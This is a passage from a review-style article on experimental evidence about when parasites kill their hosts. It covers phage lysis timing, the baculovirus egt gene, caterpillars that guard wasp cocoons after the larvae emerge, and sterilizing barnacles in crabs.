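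The second rise is less certain than the first. Most hosts died around the first peak, so the end of the curve is based on the minority that lived much longer. The fitted equations also limit the curve's shape. The one Jensen and colleagues used allows only one turn, while Ben-Ami's allows two. Statistical tests favoured the second turn in four of the five strains and samples, but those tests also relied on few very old hosts.

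If the rise is real, a *Pasteuria* that killed as late as possible would produce the most spores. Ben-Ami points out the spores can remain infectious for years in pond mud, so releasing them a few weeks sooner adds little to the time they have to find a host. But the host may die of something else first. Where water fleas die of other causes at a rate of 0.05 a day, only 37 percent would survive another 20 days, and spore output would have to rise 2.7-fold to compensate. Ben-Ami adds that selection acts only weakly on what happens in old hosts, so the bacterium might not evolve towards the later peak even if it were higher.

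The theory of parasitic castration assumes that the host's offspring use resources the parasite could have used, and the same data support this. Each additional offspring a water flea produced was associated with roughly 10,000 to 18,000 fewer parasite spores.

### Phages with altered lysis times

Phages allow a stricter test than the water fleas, where researchers did not choose when each host would die. A small genetic change can alter a phage's lysis time without changing the rest of the virus. Phage lambda makes a protein called holin, which accumulates in the bacterium's membrane until it abruptly forms holes and the cell bursts. Different versions of the holin gene make the holes form earlier or later.

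Kannoly and colleagues used lambda strains that differed only in this gene. They filmed about 100 infected bacteria per strain under a microscope and found average lysis times ranging from 30 to 140 minutes. The ordinary, or wild-type, phage averaged 63 minutes.

They then grew each strain separately with rapidly dividing bacteria, starting with about a thousand bacteria for every virus. After three hours they filtered out the bacteria, diluted the free viruses a thousandfold and added them to a fresh culture. They did this five times. To keep up its numbers, a strain had to multiply a thousandfold every three hours.

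Strains with lysis times between 60 and 100 minutes produced the most viruses. Outside that range, output fell by up to a factor of a million. The 140-minute strain declined most steeply, followed by the 122-minute strain. The fastest strains also did badly, because each burst released few viruses. Against the trend, the 30-minute strain finished ahead of the 32-minute strain. Kannoly and colleagues attribute this to chance differences in dilution and in how soon the first viruses infected a cell, which later transfers could magnify.

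The slow strains lost many of their offspring at the filter. A phage that takes 140 minutes to burst its host has time for only one burst in three hours. Its offspring may have infected new cells by then, but the filter removes those cells with the viruses still inside. Kannoly and colleagues intended this to resemble a gut, which regularly flushes out bacteria and phages. The best range therefore partly reflects the three-hour schedule. The 51-minute strain that did best in the experiment Roughgarden used would fall below the best range here.

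The researchers had no basis for predicting where the optimum would lie, so their results are good evidence that killing too early or too late reduces the phage's fitness, but they do not confirm any formula for the best time. In an earlier comparison of lambda strains, which they cite, the best lysis time and the phages' growth rates both differed from a formula's predictions. The wild type falls within the productive range, which suggests that selection has shaped its timing, although the range is wide and the wild type is near its lower end.

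### Phages that did not evolve to the optimum

A more demanding test is to let a phage evolve and see whether its lysis time reaches the predicted value. Chantranupong and Heineman (2012) did this with two small phages, ΦX174 and ST-1, in *A common, non-optimal phenotypic endpoint in experimental adaptations of bacteriophage lysis time*. They measured the lysis interval, which is the time from when the first new virus is complete to when the cell bursts. For ΦX174, which reached 23.4 doublings an hour, Roughgarden's model puts the best interval at one divided by the growth rate, or 3.7 minutes. Allowing for variation between cells raises the prediction to 5.5 minutes.

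The researchers repeatedly transferred the phages to fresh bacteria, for a total of about 25 to 70 hours of growth. In every condition they tested, the phages ended up killing later than the model predicted.

| Phage and conditions | Predicted lysis interval (minutes) | Interval after evolution (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| ΦX174 on ordinary bacteria | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| ΦX174 on bacteria that at first it could not burst | 5.5 | 11.2 |
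| The same, with bacteria much scarcer | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| ST-1 | 4.7 | 8.0 |

On ordinary bacteria, ΦX174 began with a lysis interval of about 8 minutes, which did not change significantly over some 120 generations. The phage evolved in other ways, and its growth rate rose by 2.6 doublings an hour. The researchers estimated that reaching the optimal lysis interval would have added another 4.3 doublings an hour, enough to produce about 20 times as many viruses in one hour.

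The bacteria in the second row of the table lacked a protein that ΦX174 needs to burst them. Phage mutants that could do without the protein soon appeared, with changes in the lysis gene, so lysis was able to evolve. Yet the phage's lysis interval settled at almost the same length as on ordinary bacteria. To check whether they had miscalculated the optimal interval, the researchers then made bacteria scarcer, which lengthened the predicted optimum. The interval again ended up at about the same length.

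ST-1 shortened its interval from 10.4 minutes to 8.0, a much smaller change than the predicted drop to 4.7. It also began producing new viruses about two minutes sooner, a change the model does not cover. None of its mutations was in the one gene known to control lysis.

Chantranupong and Heineman consider genetic constraint the most likely explanation. In ΦX174, the lysis gene overlaps a gene for a protein that helps assemble new viruses, so a mutation that speeds up lysis may impair assembly. The phage that had adapted to the resistant bacteria had an interval of only 8.9 minutes when returned to ordinary bacteria. This suggests that faster killing was possible but had some disadvantage that kept it from spreading.

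Tests on other phages gave mixed results. Kannoly and colleagues report that phage RB69 evolved shorter lysis times when bacteria were plentiful, as theory predicts, though it is unclear whether these times were optimal. Phage T7 recovered its ability to burst cells after researchers deleted one of its lysis genes. But when they selected T7 for late lysis, it did not reach the predicted optimum, apparently because virus production did not keep rising steadily in cells that burst late.

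Selection thus seems better at moving lysis time in the predicted direction than at bringing it to the predicted value. A bacterium infected with ΦX174 lives several minutes longer than the model's optimum, and the delay apparently doesn't benefit the phage. A parasite may therefore leave its host alive for longer simply because it lacks a mutation that would kill the host sooner without much harm to the parasite in other ways.

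The predicted optimum may also be wrong, because the phage that grows fastest alone does not always win. In simulations by Smith and colleagues, a slower phage beat a faster one, and they explain one way this can happen using lysis times of 19 and 10 minutes as an example. The slower phage infects some of the last healthy bacteria just before the faster phage's final burst. The faster phage's offspring then find no healthy cells, and many decay or stick to bacteria that are already infected. When the slower phage bursts its cells, it releases a larger batch of offspring, which outnumber the faster phage's remaining offspring.

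Smith and colleagues call this effect population resonance. It disappeared when they simulated viruses that neither decayed nor stuck to infected cells. It also depended on the phages infecting cells at about the same time, as they do when an experimenter adds them all to a flask at once. Smith and colleagues therefore warn that an optimal lysis time found in an evolution experiment may result from the laboratory procedure. Kannoly and colleagues grew their strains separately, so this kind of competition cannot explain their result.

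The two studies also differ on variation in lysis time. Lambda strains with average lysis times close to the wild type's varied less in when they burst their hosts than other strains did, and Kannoly and colleagues suggest that selection may favour such precision where viruses are regularly washed away. In the simulations, however, variable timing was an advantage when bacteria were scarce, because it meant some offspring were free whenever a healthy cell became available. Nobody has yet settled the question by competing phages that have the same average lysis time but differ in how much it varies.

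### A virus gene that keeps caterpillars feeding

Baculoviruses infect insects, mainly caterpillars, and convert most of the body into virus. The virus particles sit inside protein capsules called occlusion bodies. When the dead caterpillar disintegrates, it releases millions of these onto the leaves, where other caterpillars eat them.

Redman, Wilson and Cory (2016), in *Trade‐offs and mixed infections in an obligate‐killing insect pathogen*, compared eight natural variants of a baculovirus that kills the African armyworm. On average, the variants took between 90 and 105 hours to kill. Among larvae infected with the same variant, those that took longer to die contained more occlusion bodies, with no peak in yield like the one found in water fleas.

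Redman and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how the hosts grow. A young caterpillar is still growing fast, so each extra hour gives the virus more tissue to convert. A water flea's growth levels off at about the age when *Pasteuria* is most productive. If this is right, a baculovirus might also do worse by keeping its host alive longer once the caterpillar is close to pupating, because the virus can multiply only in the larva.

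The comparison between variants was less clear. Those that killed more slowly on average tended to yield more, but the trend was not quite statistically significant and depended heavily on the original wild mixture from which the researchers had separated the variants. The mixture killed in about 91 hours and yielded less than any single variant, perhaps because its variants competed. The evidence that long infections are productive is therefore stronger than the evidence that viruses which inherit a slower killing time yield more.

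Most baculoviruses of moths and butterflies carry a gene, *egt*, that allows a more direct test. It encodes an enzyme that inactivates the caterpillar's moulting hormone by attaching a sugar to it. Caterpillars stop eating while they prepare to moult, for perhaps 24 hours according to Penn State, so blocking the moult keeps them feeding.

The enzyme can do this without any virus. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *The expression of ecdysteroid UDP-glucosyltransferase enhances cocoon shell ratio*, engineered silkworms to make the enzyme. The silkworms' moulting hormone levels fell, and they fed for longer and failed to turn into pupae.

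In *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour*, Han, van Houte and colleagues (2015) removed the *egt* gene from a baculovirus that infects the beet armyworm. Larvae infected with either of two intact strains lived for an average of about 74 hours, while those infected with the virus lacking *egt* lived for 65. Putting the gene back raised the average to 76 hours, which shows that the deletion caused the difference. A virus that kept nearly all of the gene but could not produce the normal enzyme killed larvae in 69 hours, although the difference from one of the intact strains fell just short of statistical significance.

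The extra hours also changed where the caterpillars died. Many baculoviruses cause their hosts to climb shortly before death, which is called tree-top disease, and the liquefying body then spreads virus over the leaves below. Han and colleagues kept infected larvae in jars 12 centimetres high, lined with wire mesh and lit from above. Larvae with the intact virus began to climb about 52 hours after infection and died high up. Nearly all those infected with the virus lacking *egt* had died by then, at the bottom of the jar. They conclude that the gene makes climbing possible by keeping the larva alive long enough. They did not measure whether dying higher up led to more infections.

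They also did not count the virus. Wilson, O'Reilly and colleagues (2000) did, using another baculovirus in cabbage looper caterpillars. Deleting *egt* shortened the time to death by 11 percent in both the second and fourth larval stages, but detectably reduced the virus yield only in the fourth.

The gene's effect on killing time also varies. Han and colleagues cite work in which deleting it from the same virus did not significantly change how long third-stage cabbage loopers and beet armyworms survived. In some other pairs of virus and host, the gene shortened the host's life. Its effect seems to depend on the caterpillar's age, the dose of virus and the species involved. The results support the general claim that a longer-lived host can yield more virus, but they do not show that *egt* always works by prolonging life.

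The same trade-off appears in pest control. Farmers want a virus that kills caterpillars before they eat much of the crop, and deleting *egt* is one way to make it kill sooner. *Expressing Double-Stranded RNAs of Insect Hormone-Related Genes Enhances Baculovirus Insecticidal Activity* describes a bollworm virus that already lacked the gene. When researchers modified it to interfere with another part of the insect's hormone system, it killed even faster, but the dead larvae contained fewer occlusion bodies. Manufacturers grow such viruses in live caterpillars, so the study suggests that they might do better to start from a virus with *egt* intact.

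### Timing without foresight

The experiments with altered genes show that the time of the host's death can change how many offspring a parasite leaves, which is enough for natural selection to act on that timing. They do not show that a parasite keeps its host alive because it anticipates needing it. A bacterium infected with lambda bursts when enough holin collects in its membrane, and a caterpillar survives longer because an enzyme disables one of its hormones. Neither process requires the virus to have information about the future.

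When bacteria became scarce, the best lysis interval in the model lengthened by about three minutes, but ΦX174 did not lyse its hosts any later. The slow-lysing strains of lambda lost most of their offspring at the filter in every transfer, and their numbers kept falling. Both phages would have benefited from adjusting their timing to expected conditions, but neither appears to have done so.

Some phages do respond to their surroundings. In lysis inhibition, a phage delays bursting its host when viruses are already numerous compared with bacteria. Smith and colleagues note that this would be an advantage, since viruses released then are likely to be lost. The bacterium therefore lives longer when a replacement would be hard to find. The phage needs only to react to present crowding, not to plan ahead, and selection would favour that reaction if crowding had usually meant a shortage of hosts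 in the past.

An experiment could try to distinguish this kind of reaction from anticipation by making the cue misleading. Researchers could crowd the phages and then supply fresh bacteria on a regular schedule, so that delaying became a disadvantage. If the phages still delayed, they would be responding to the crowding rather than to the supply of bacteria that followed it. A phage lineage that stopped delaying after many generations would most likely have evolved a different response, because selection would have removed the strains that delayed. To demonstrate anticipation, individual parasites would have to adjust to a change in a way that neither a present cue nor their ancestors' experience could explain. None of the experiments on when parasites kill their hosts included such a test.

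These experiments also left dependence unchanged. The beet armyworm virus cannot multiply outside a caterpillar, whether or not it has the *egt* gene, but without the gene it cannot keep the caterpillar feeding and kills it about nine hours sooner. The caterpillar gains little from the extra nine hours, because the enzyme that prolongs its life also interferes with the moults it would need to become an adult.

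## Experiments on parasitoid wasps and caterpillars before and after the larva leaves

Many parasitoid wasps inject polydnaviruses into caterpillars along with their eggs. Unlike baculoviruses, these viruses cannot copy themselves in the caterpillar and multiply only in the female wasp's reproductive tract. Their DNA enters the caterpillar's cells, which then make viral proteins that help the young wasps. *Evolution of koinobiont parasitoid host regulation and consequences for indirect plant defence* (Cuny and Poelman, 2022) describes three other sources of substances that alter the host: the mother's venom, the wasp larvae, and teratocytes, which are cells from the membrane around the egg that drift in the caterpillar's blood after the egg hatches. Researchers can remove or inject these agents separately to find out which of them harm the host and how late it could still have survived.

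### Disabling the host's defences

An insect's main defence against a wasp egg is to wall it in. Blood cells stick to the egg in layers, forming a capsule that darkens with melanin and poisons or starves the wasp inside. *Transforming hosts into nurseries and nutrients*, a review published in November 2025, lists dozens of wasp molecules that interfere with this process.

Some wasp molecules destroy the host's blood cells or the organ that makes them. *Cotesia kariyai*, a relative of the hornworm's parasitoid, reduces the number of circulating blood cells in its host by about 78 percent within a day. *Leptopilina heterotoma*, which attacks fruit-fly larvae, has a venom protein that breaks down the organ where the fly's blood cells form. Silencing the gene for this protein reduced the wasp's success rate from 77 percent to 27 percent. Other molecules leave the blood cells alive but prevent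 them from spreading over the wasp's egg. One from *Leptopilina boulardi* reduced the rate of encapsulation from 81 percent to 22 percent.

The virus of *Microplitis demolitor* acts inside the host's cells. Insect cells keep their immune genes off with an inhibitor protein, which they destroy when they detect an infection. The virus supplies a similar inhibitor that lacks the parts the cell needs to destroy it, so the genes stay off.

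A caterpillar without defences could die of a bacterial infection, and the wasp larvae would die with it. The teratocytes of *M. demolitor* release large amounts of antimicrobial proteins. In the diamondback moth, one protein from the virus of *Cotesia vestalis* reduces the number of blood cells but also helps clear bacteria. The review infers from such findings that wasps make up for some of the immunity they take away. If so, the larvae's dependence gives the caterpillar some active protection, but only against causes of death other than the wasps.

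Heat waves can kill the developing wasps and also disrupt their symbiotic virus. According to the dataset *Data from: The role of a viral symbiont in the thermal mismatch of host-parasitoid interactions*, high temperatures changed the activity of the viral genes in hornworms, and the virus suppressed the caterpillars' immunity less effectively for days afterwards.

### Stunted hosts and enlarged hosts

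A koinobiont larva does not always benefit when its host grows more. Cuny and Poelman compiled measurements of parasitized and healthy insects. In most cases, parasitism reduced the host's weight or food intake, typically by about 80 percent and at most by 97 percent. In a smaller number of cases, it increased the host's weight or food intake, typically by about 40 percent and at most by 81 percent.

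They relate the difference to how the larva feeds. Some larvae have to eat nearly the whole caterpillar before they can pupate, and may be trapped inside and die if it is too large. Larvae that feed on blood can leave the rest of the body behind, so a large host is no danger to them, and a brood of dozens may need one. If a caterpillar lives in the open, where a predator may eat it along with the larva inside, a wasp that develops quickly in a small host may do better than one that waits for a large one.

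The same parasitoid species can have opposite effects on different hosts. Larvae of the wasp *Meteorus pulchricornis* feed on the host's blood and develop one to a host. Oriental armyworms that carry a larva reach only about 3 percent of their normal maximum weight. Parasitized caterpillars of the much smaller diamondback moth grow 30 percent heavier than healthy ones, apparently because they would otherwise not provide enough food for the larva.

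Hosts also tend to grow larger when they contain more larvae of the same wasp species. This fits the idea that the larvae's greater need leads to a larger host, but wasps also tend to lay more eggs in caterpillars that are already large, which could explain part of the pattern. The extra growth does not help the caterpillar become a moth, because the substances that keep it feeding often also keep it from pupating.

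Many of these substances act on the moulting hormone that the baculovirus gene *egt* also targets. One protein from the virus of *C. vestalis* binds to part of the signalling chain that switches on hormone production. The virus and the teratocytes also release short strands of RNA that reduce the number of hormone receptors, which delays moulting and metamorphosis by about 12 hours. *Asobara japonica*, a wasp that attacks fruit flies, destroys the tissues from which the adult fly would form while the larva is still alive, without affecting the hormones.

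Wasps whose larvae feed on blood can also damage the caterpillar's fat body, the organ that stores its reserves. Teratocytes of *C. kariyai* attach to the fat body and dissolve the sheath that holds it together. The virus of *C. vestalis* causes the caterpillar to lose 20 to 50 percent of its stored fat over part of its larval life. When researchers silenced the viral gene responsible, the fat returned almost to normal. A caterpillar with its organs in place may therefore have few reserves left when the wasps come out.

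### The last meal of *Toxoneuron nigriceps*

The larva of the wasp *Toxoneuron nigriceps* grows inside the tobacco budworm, a caterpillar that damages cotton and tobacco, then leaves its blood-filled body and turns round to eat it. The wasp can lay its egg in a budworm at any of the caterpillar's five larval stages. The young wasp larva delays its development until the caterpillar reaches the last stage, because a smaller one would not contain enough food.

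By then the budworm can no longer become a moth. According to *Role of Ovarian Proteins Secreted by Toxoneuron nigriceps*, the wasp's virus shuts down the glands that produce the moulting hormone, and the teratocytes convert the hormone into inactive substances. In one of the measurements that Cuny and Poelman collected, parasitized budworms ate about 75 percent less than healthy ones.

On the eleventh or twelfth day after the attack, the larva cuts a hole in the caterpillar's side and pushes out head first. When about three-quarters of its body is outside, it bends round, makes a second hole further back and puts its head in. It eats for two or three hours, pulling the front of the caterpillar towards itself as it consumes the tissue. The larva is small and pale green when it emerges, and plump and white with fat after the meal.

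*Post-Egression Host Tissue Feeding is Another Strategy of Host Regulation* describes an experiment in which researchers stopped some larvae from feeding on the caterpillar after leaving it. As each of these larvae came out, the researchers gently moved the caterpillar's body away from the larva's head and kept the two apart for three hours. Other larvae fed as usual. The researchers then put every larva in a gelatine capsule to pupate and followed 50 from each group.

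| Outcome | Larvae that fed | Larvae kept from feeding |
|---|---|---|
| Made a cocoon | 98% | 76% |
| Cocoons that produced a normal adult | 100% | 58% |
| Survival of the adults | 80% lived more than four weeks | 20% lived one week |

These percentages imply that about 49 of the 50 fed larvae became normal adults, compared with about 22 of the 50 unfed ones. Those 22 looked normal but were only half the usual size, and the researchers doubted that even they would have survived outdoors. Most of the other cocoons in the unfed group produced wasps with stunted wings, and the rest contained dead wasps.

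The larva might also use its grip on the caterpillar as an anchor while pulling out the rest of its body, so some of the harm could have come from a disturbed exit. Most of it more likely came from lost food, because the unfed larvae weighed much less after the three hours and made cocoons about half as heavy. The researchers had a hint of this from earlier attempts to rear the wasp on an artificial diet, in which larvae reached the same stage but never made cocoons.

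*Toxoneuron* therefore kills the budworm by eating it after leaving its body. The larva still needs the host's contents at that point, and this last feeding is its largest. The experiment would have shown more about the host if the researchers had reported how long the uneaten budworms lived.

Another wasp, *Microplitis croceipes*, develops in the same species of caterpillar but does little damage when it emerges. The budworm stays alive for a few days, coiled around the wasp's cocoon. The *Toxoneuron* study suggests two reasons for the difference. *Microplitis* makes its cocoon on an exposed leaf, where a live caterpillar can hide or defend it, while *Toxoneuron* pupates underground in a chamber the budworm has already built. *Toxoneuron* is also much larger and probably needs more food.

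This comparison covers only two species, which also differ in other ways. A similar pair attacks *Psalis pennatula*, a caterpillar that feeds on rice. Mohan and Sinu (2017), in *Parasitoid wasp usurps its host to guard its pupa against hyperparasitoids*, report that *Microplitis pennatulae* leaves the caterpillar alive, while a wasp of the genus *Charops* kills it on the way out and hangs its cocoon from the leaf. *Charops* thus pupates above ground without a guard, so parasitoids with exposed cocoons do not always leave the host alive.

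### Caterpillars that guard cocoons

Entomologists have long suspected that parasitoids benefit from the defensive reflexes of hosts they leave alive, an idea known as the usurpation hypothesis. To test it, researchers have to compare how well the wasps survive with and without the caterpillar, preferably outdoors, where a large caterpillar might also attract predators.

Grosman and colleagues tested whether caterpillars protect the pupae of *Glyptapanteles* wasps in Brazil. They removed the caterpillar from 43 percent of 118 batches of pupae, chosen at random, and attached each batch to a separate guava tree. Three days later, about halfway through the pupal stage, they collected the batches and counted the losses. Mortality was twice as high in unguarded batches as in guarded ones, and predators such as ants and bugs accounted for nearly all of the difference. Hyperparasitoids, which are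 wasps that lay their eggs in other parasitoids, destroyed only about 3 percent of the pupae whether or not a caterpillar was there.

A quarter of the exposed caterpillars disappeared during the three days, probably because predators took them. The pupae they had been guarding did as badly as those whose caterpillar the researchers had removed. Some predators may have come for the caterpillar and then eaten the pupae as well. On balance, though, the pupae benefited from the caterpillar's presence.

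Laboratory tests showed how the caterpillars helped. When Grosman and colleagues put a predatory bug on a twig, 17 of 19 parasitized caterpillars lashed out at it, compared with one of 20 healthy ones. The parasitized caterpillars drove the bug off or knocked it down in 58 percent of encounters. Healthy caterpillars never knocked one down, but the bug gave up in 15 percent of encounters.

Mohan and Sinu tested whether a guard could also keep away hyperparasitoids. They put a hyperparasitoid in a tube with a pupa of *M. pennatulae* and watched for five minutes. All ten unguarded pupae were attacked, usually within about 40 seconds. When a caterpillar lay over the pupa, the hyperparasitoid succeeded in only six of 20 trials and took almost four minutes on average. These successes came so late that longer trials might have produced more. The experiment therefore shows that a guard delays hyperparasitoids,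 but not that 70 percent of guarded pupae would escape them in a rice field.

Until the wasp larva came out, parasitized *Psalis* caterpillars fed and walked as much as healthy ones, and they did not react strongly when the researchers touched them with a paintbrush. Afterwards they stopped feeding and walking, and every one thrashed at the brush.

The *Glyptapanteles* caterpillars changed just as suddenly, and the change lasted even without the pupae nearby. Grosman and colleagues removed the pupae from half of a group of 17 parasitized caterpillars and put those pupae beside healthy caterpillars. The parasitized caterpillars barely moved, whether or not their pupae had been removed, while the healthy ones kept walking and feeding.

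### Manipulation or stress-induced sleep

The larvae of *Cotesia congregata* are vulnerable while leaving the hornworm and afterwards. Hornworms bite at anything that hurts their skin, and one that is still feeding will eat the cocoons. *The parasitic wasp Cotesia congregata uses multiple mechanisms to control host (Manduca sexta) behaviour* (Adamo, Kovalko and colleagues, 2016) investigates how the larvae avoid both dangers.

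Researchers pressed the caterpillars' skin with filaments that bend at a known force. In healthy hornworms, a force of about 10 millinewtons provokes a bite half the time. When pressed within a millimetre of an emerging wasp larva, none of ten parasitized caterpillars responded, even to six times that force, although all could still feel the filament five to ten millimetres from the larva. The numbness wore off within a day. By then the larvae were in their cocoons and benefited from a caterpillar that struck at intruders.

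The caterpillar does not start feeding again after the wasps emerge. Adamo and colleagues kept nearly mature wasp larvae in a nutrient solution for a day and injected the solution into healthy hornworms, which then gained less weight than usual. Solution from younger larvae had no such effect, which suggests that the older ones secrete something that reduces feeding. The researchers also found that a gene for an immune signalling protein becomes more active in the caterpillar when the wasps emerge. Healthy caterpillars injected with this protein ate less for a day but were gaining weight normally by the next. An immune reaction could therefore start the loss of appetite, but something else must make it permanent.

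In *Is direct bodyguard manipulation a parasitoid-induced stress sleep?*, Mohan and Sinu (2022) propose that the caterpillar's own response to injury explains much of its behaviour. After wounding, heat or infection, fruit flies and roundworms enter a sleep-like state in which they stop moving and feeding. Caterpillars enter a similar state before a moult. An emerging wasp injures its host much more than a scratch would, so it may trigger the same state and gain a guard with very little effort.

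The physiology offers some support. Hornworms use less energy after the wasps have emerged, and their brains accumulate substances related to one that promotes stress-induced sleep in flies. The caterpillars become hyperactive if researchers remove part of the brain, so they are not too weak to move. Miles, Chen and colleagues likewise found that the nerves and muscles for chewing still worked in caterpillars that had stopped chewing (*Manduca sexta caterpillars parasitized by the wasp Cotesia congregata stop chewing*, 2023).

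Sleeping animals are normally harder to rouse, but these caterpillars respond to the touch of a brush. Mohan and Sinu suggest that octopamine, a stress hormone that rises sharply when the wasps emerge, makes the touch receptors more sensitive. Octopamine can also suppress feeding in a healthy hornworm, and a drug that blocks the hormone restores the caterpillar's appetite. The drug doesn't restore appetite in a hornworm that wasps have just left, so octopamine alone cannot be keeping it from eating.

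Hornworms begin to eat and move less about a day before the wasps emerge, so the exit wounds cannot start this change, though they may deepen or prolong it. In a pilot test, Grosman and colleagues damaged healthy caterpillars and saw no guarding behaviour. Adamo and colleagues found that a prick with a sterile pin did not activate the immune genes they measured. Neither test rules out a response to injury, because a pinprick does much less damage than a hundred larvae leaving the body.

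Adamo and colleagues describe experiments in which hornworms received transplanted wasp larvae without any venom or virus. These hornworms stopped feeding and moving much as naturally parasitized ones do. Caterpillars with the virus, venom and teratocytes but no larvae kept eating and grew abnormally large. The larvae therefore seem able to start the change in behavior on their own.

Some wasp larvae may also help to maintain the change in the host's behaviour. Grosman and colleagues opened caterpillars three or four days after the wasps had emerged, found one or two active larvae still inside, and suggested that these larvae give up their chance to pupate and keep the host guarding the others. Hornworms usually contain stranded larvae as well, about 18 on average in one group of 35 caterpillars. But two of the 35 contained none and still stopped feeding like the rest, so stranded larvae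 are probably not essential to the change in that species.

The virus may also play a part. McMillan, Herbison and colleagues (2024), in *The caterpillar Manduca sexta brain shows changes in gene expression*, found more viral gene activity and more viral protein in the hornworm's brain when the wasps emerged. The nervous system also made more antimicrobial proteins, as expected under the stress-sleep explanation, and the brain sent fewer signals to the rest of the body. In the diamondback moth, Shi, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *The Endoparasitoid, Cotesia vestalis, Regulates Host Physiology*, found that parasitism reduces or delays the activity of genes for several signalling molecules in the brain. These changes accompany parasitism, but researchers have not yet shown which of them stop the caterpillar feeding.

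Stress-induced sleep and manipulation are compatible explanations. The wasps could be exploiting a response that evolved to help injured insects recover, and Adamo and colleagues suspect that the wasps amplify it. Grosman and colleagues add that even if guarding began as a side effect of infection, selection would favour wasps that induced it more reliably. It would now be impossible to tell whether guarding is a side effect or an adaptation. Whichever mechanism produces the behaviour, the field experiment shows that the wasps benefit from it.

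### Starvation, injury and being eaten

The hosts in these experiments died at very different times after the wasp larvae came out.

| Wasp | Host | What happens to the host | When it dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toxoneuron nigriceps* | Tobacco budworm | The larva eats its tissues | During the wasp's exit and last meal |
| *Charops* species | *Psalis pennatula* | Dies as the larva leaves | At once |
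| *Microplitis pennatulae* | *Psalis pennatula* | Stops feeding and guards | After about 80 hours |
| *Glyptapanteles* species | *Thyrinteina leucocerae* | Stops feeding and guards | After six or seven days |
| *Cotesia congregata* | Tobacco hornworm | Stops feeding and guards | Within about two weeks |

The departure of the adult wasps cannot be what kills the *Glyptapanteles* caterpillars, although they die at about that time. Grosman and colleagues report that all the parasitized caterpillars in their movement experiment died, including those whose pupae they had cut away days earlier. Whatever killed these caterpillars had already begun when the larvae left.

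Starvation is the most obvious possible cause of death, because none of the guarding caterpillars eat. The evidence is best for the hornworm, which can live for up to two weeks after the wasp larvae emerge. The adult wasps leave their cocoons after four or five days, so the caterpillar may live for more than a week after it stops being useful to them. For *Psalis* and *Thyrinteina*, the researchers recorded when the caterpillars died but did not establish why. They could have tested for starvation by withholding food from healthy caterpillars of the same age and checking whether they died as quickly.

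Exit wounds do not seem to kill hornworms directly, even though a hundred or more larvae may bore through the skin. The caterpillars regain feeling and their defensive strike within a day. Adamo and colleagues suggest that the immune reaction helps the wounds clot and protects them from infection. At that stage, the wasps benefit from this as much as the caterpillar does. If a wound keeps leaking, the silk thread tying the cocoon to the caterpillar will not hold, and the wasp is lost. The wasps in the cocoons also die if the caterpillar dies too early.

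The hornworm's loss of appetite also protects the wasps, because a hungry caterpillar would eat them. The hornworm starves as a result, but its death has no known benefit for the wasps. Once the adult wasps have flown away, selection on the wasp favors neither shortening nor extending the caterpillar's life. The wasps need it not to eat for about five days, and they have evolved no way to restore its appetite afterwards.

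Restoring feeding would probably not produce a moth. When a heat wave killed the wasps as eggs in the experiment by Moore and colleagues, the hornworms kept eating but still failed to pupate. The caterpillars that received virus, venom and teratocytes without any wasp larvae also stayed in the larval stage. A normally parasitized hornworm is therefore harmed twice, first by the material that enters with the eggs and later by the larvae when they emerge. Starvation determines when it dies, but the injected material has probably ended its chance of reproducing weeks earlier.

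Some wasp larvae kill their hosts more directly. Cuny and Poelman mention larvae that feed from the outside and kill the host with proteins in their saliva just before pupating. Of the examples here, this is the closest to a parasitoid disposing of a host it no longer needs, though the killing may just be part of a last meal, as it is in *Toxoneuron*.

A parasitized spider can remain capable of recovery until shortly before the larva would kill it. Several wasps lay an egg on an orb-weaving spider, which goes on building webs and catching prey while the larva feeds on it. Shortly before killing the spider, the larva causes it to build an unusual, sturdy web, where the larva hangs its cocoon. In *Under the Influence* (2001), William Eberhard removed larvae of one such wasp from their spiders an hour or a few hours before the larvae would normally have made their cocoons. Some spiders still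 built a nearly normal cocoon web that night, and others built different, heavily altered webs. The larva's effect therefore continued after its removal, but several days later some of the spiders had partly returned to their usual designs.

In *Recovery of spiders from the effects of parasitic wasps*, Eberhard (2010) studied another species, in which the web changes gradually and the changes seem to come from a chemical the larva introduces. Mohan and Sinu, citing this work, say that spiders returned to normal behaviour over about two weeks once free of the larva. Eberhard suggested that the effects fade as the chemical does. According to ENN's *Parasitoid wasps may turn spiders into zombies by hacking their internal code*, he and Marcelo Gonzaga later proposed that the chemical is the spider's own moulting hormone.

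Removing the larvae saved at least some of these spiders, even though they were hours from death. A hornworm does not become a moth even if every wasp is removed. The most likely reason for the difference is that the spider's parasitoid acts through a substance that has to be renewed, whereas the virus in the hornworm inserts its DNA into the caterpillar's own and remains after the wasps have gone. Two hosts that are equally useful to their parasitoids can therefore differ greatly in whether they could survive without them. Some ladybirds recover on their own after guarding a wasp's cocoon, and go back to feeding and breeding.

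## Long-term observation of hosts that are sterilized and kept alive

Biologists can use parasitic castrators to test whether lasting dependence protects a host's life. The barnacles, flukes and insects in this group live in one host for months or years, and many never leave it, whereas a parasitoid usually needs its host for only a few weeks. If lasting dependence does protect hosts, the castrators' hosts should live about as long as uninfected animals, or longer. Most of the evidence comes from naturally infected animals, so some differences between infected and uninfected animals may have existed before the infection.

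### A barnacle in the place of a crab's eggs

*Sacculina carcini* lives in the green shore crab, which is common on European coasts. Its free-swimming larvae resemble those of other barnacles, but the adult has no limbs, mouth or gut. A female larva settles on a crab's surface and injects an infectious stage into its body (Martin, Lesny and colleagues, 2022, *Genomic Adaptations to an Endoparasitic Lifestyle*). According to *From head to rootlet*, a study of a related barnacle, this stage consists of a few simple cells. The rest of the larva dies, and the entire adult grows from the injected cells.

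The cells develop into a network of rootlets, the interna, which spreads among the crab's organs and absorbs food from its blood. Later a yellow or brown sac, the externa, grows out under the crab's abdomen, where a female crab would carry her eggs. The sac contains the barnacle's ovary and developing larvae, along with one or two dwarf males that supply sperm.

The infection castrates the crab and stops it moulting, so the crab can no longer grow or replace a lost claw. Infected males become partly female in shape, and crabs of both sexes groom the parasite's sac as a female grooms her eggs. The grooming helps the parasite because, in barnacles of this kind, a neglected sac can become fouled and begin to die (Kajimoto, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2025, *Morphological feminization in hermit crabs (family Paguridae) induced by rhizocephalan barnacles*).

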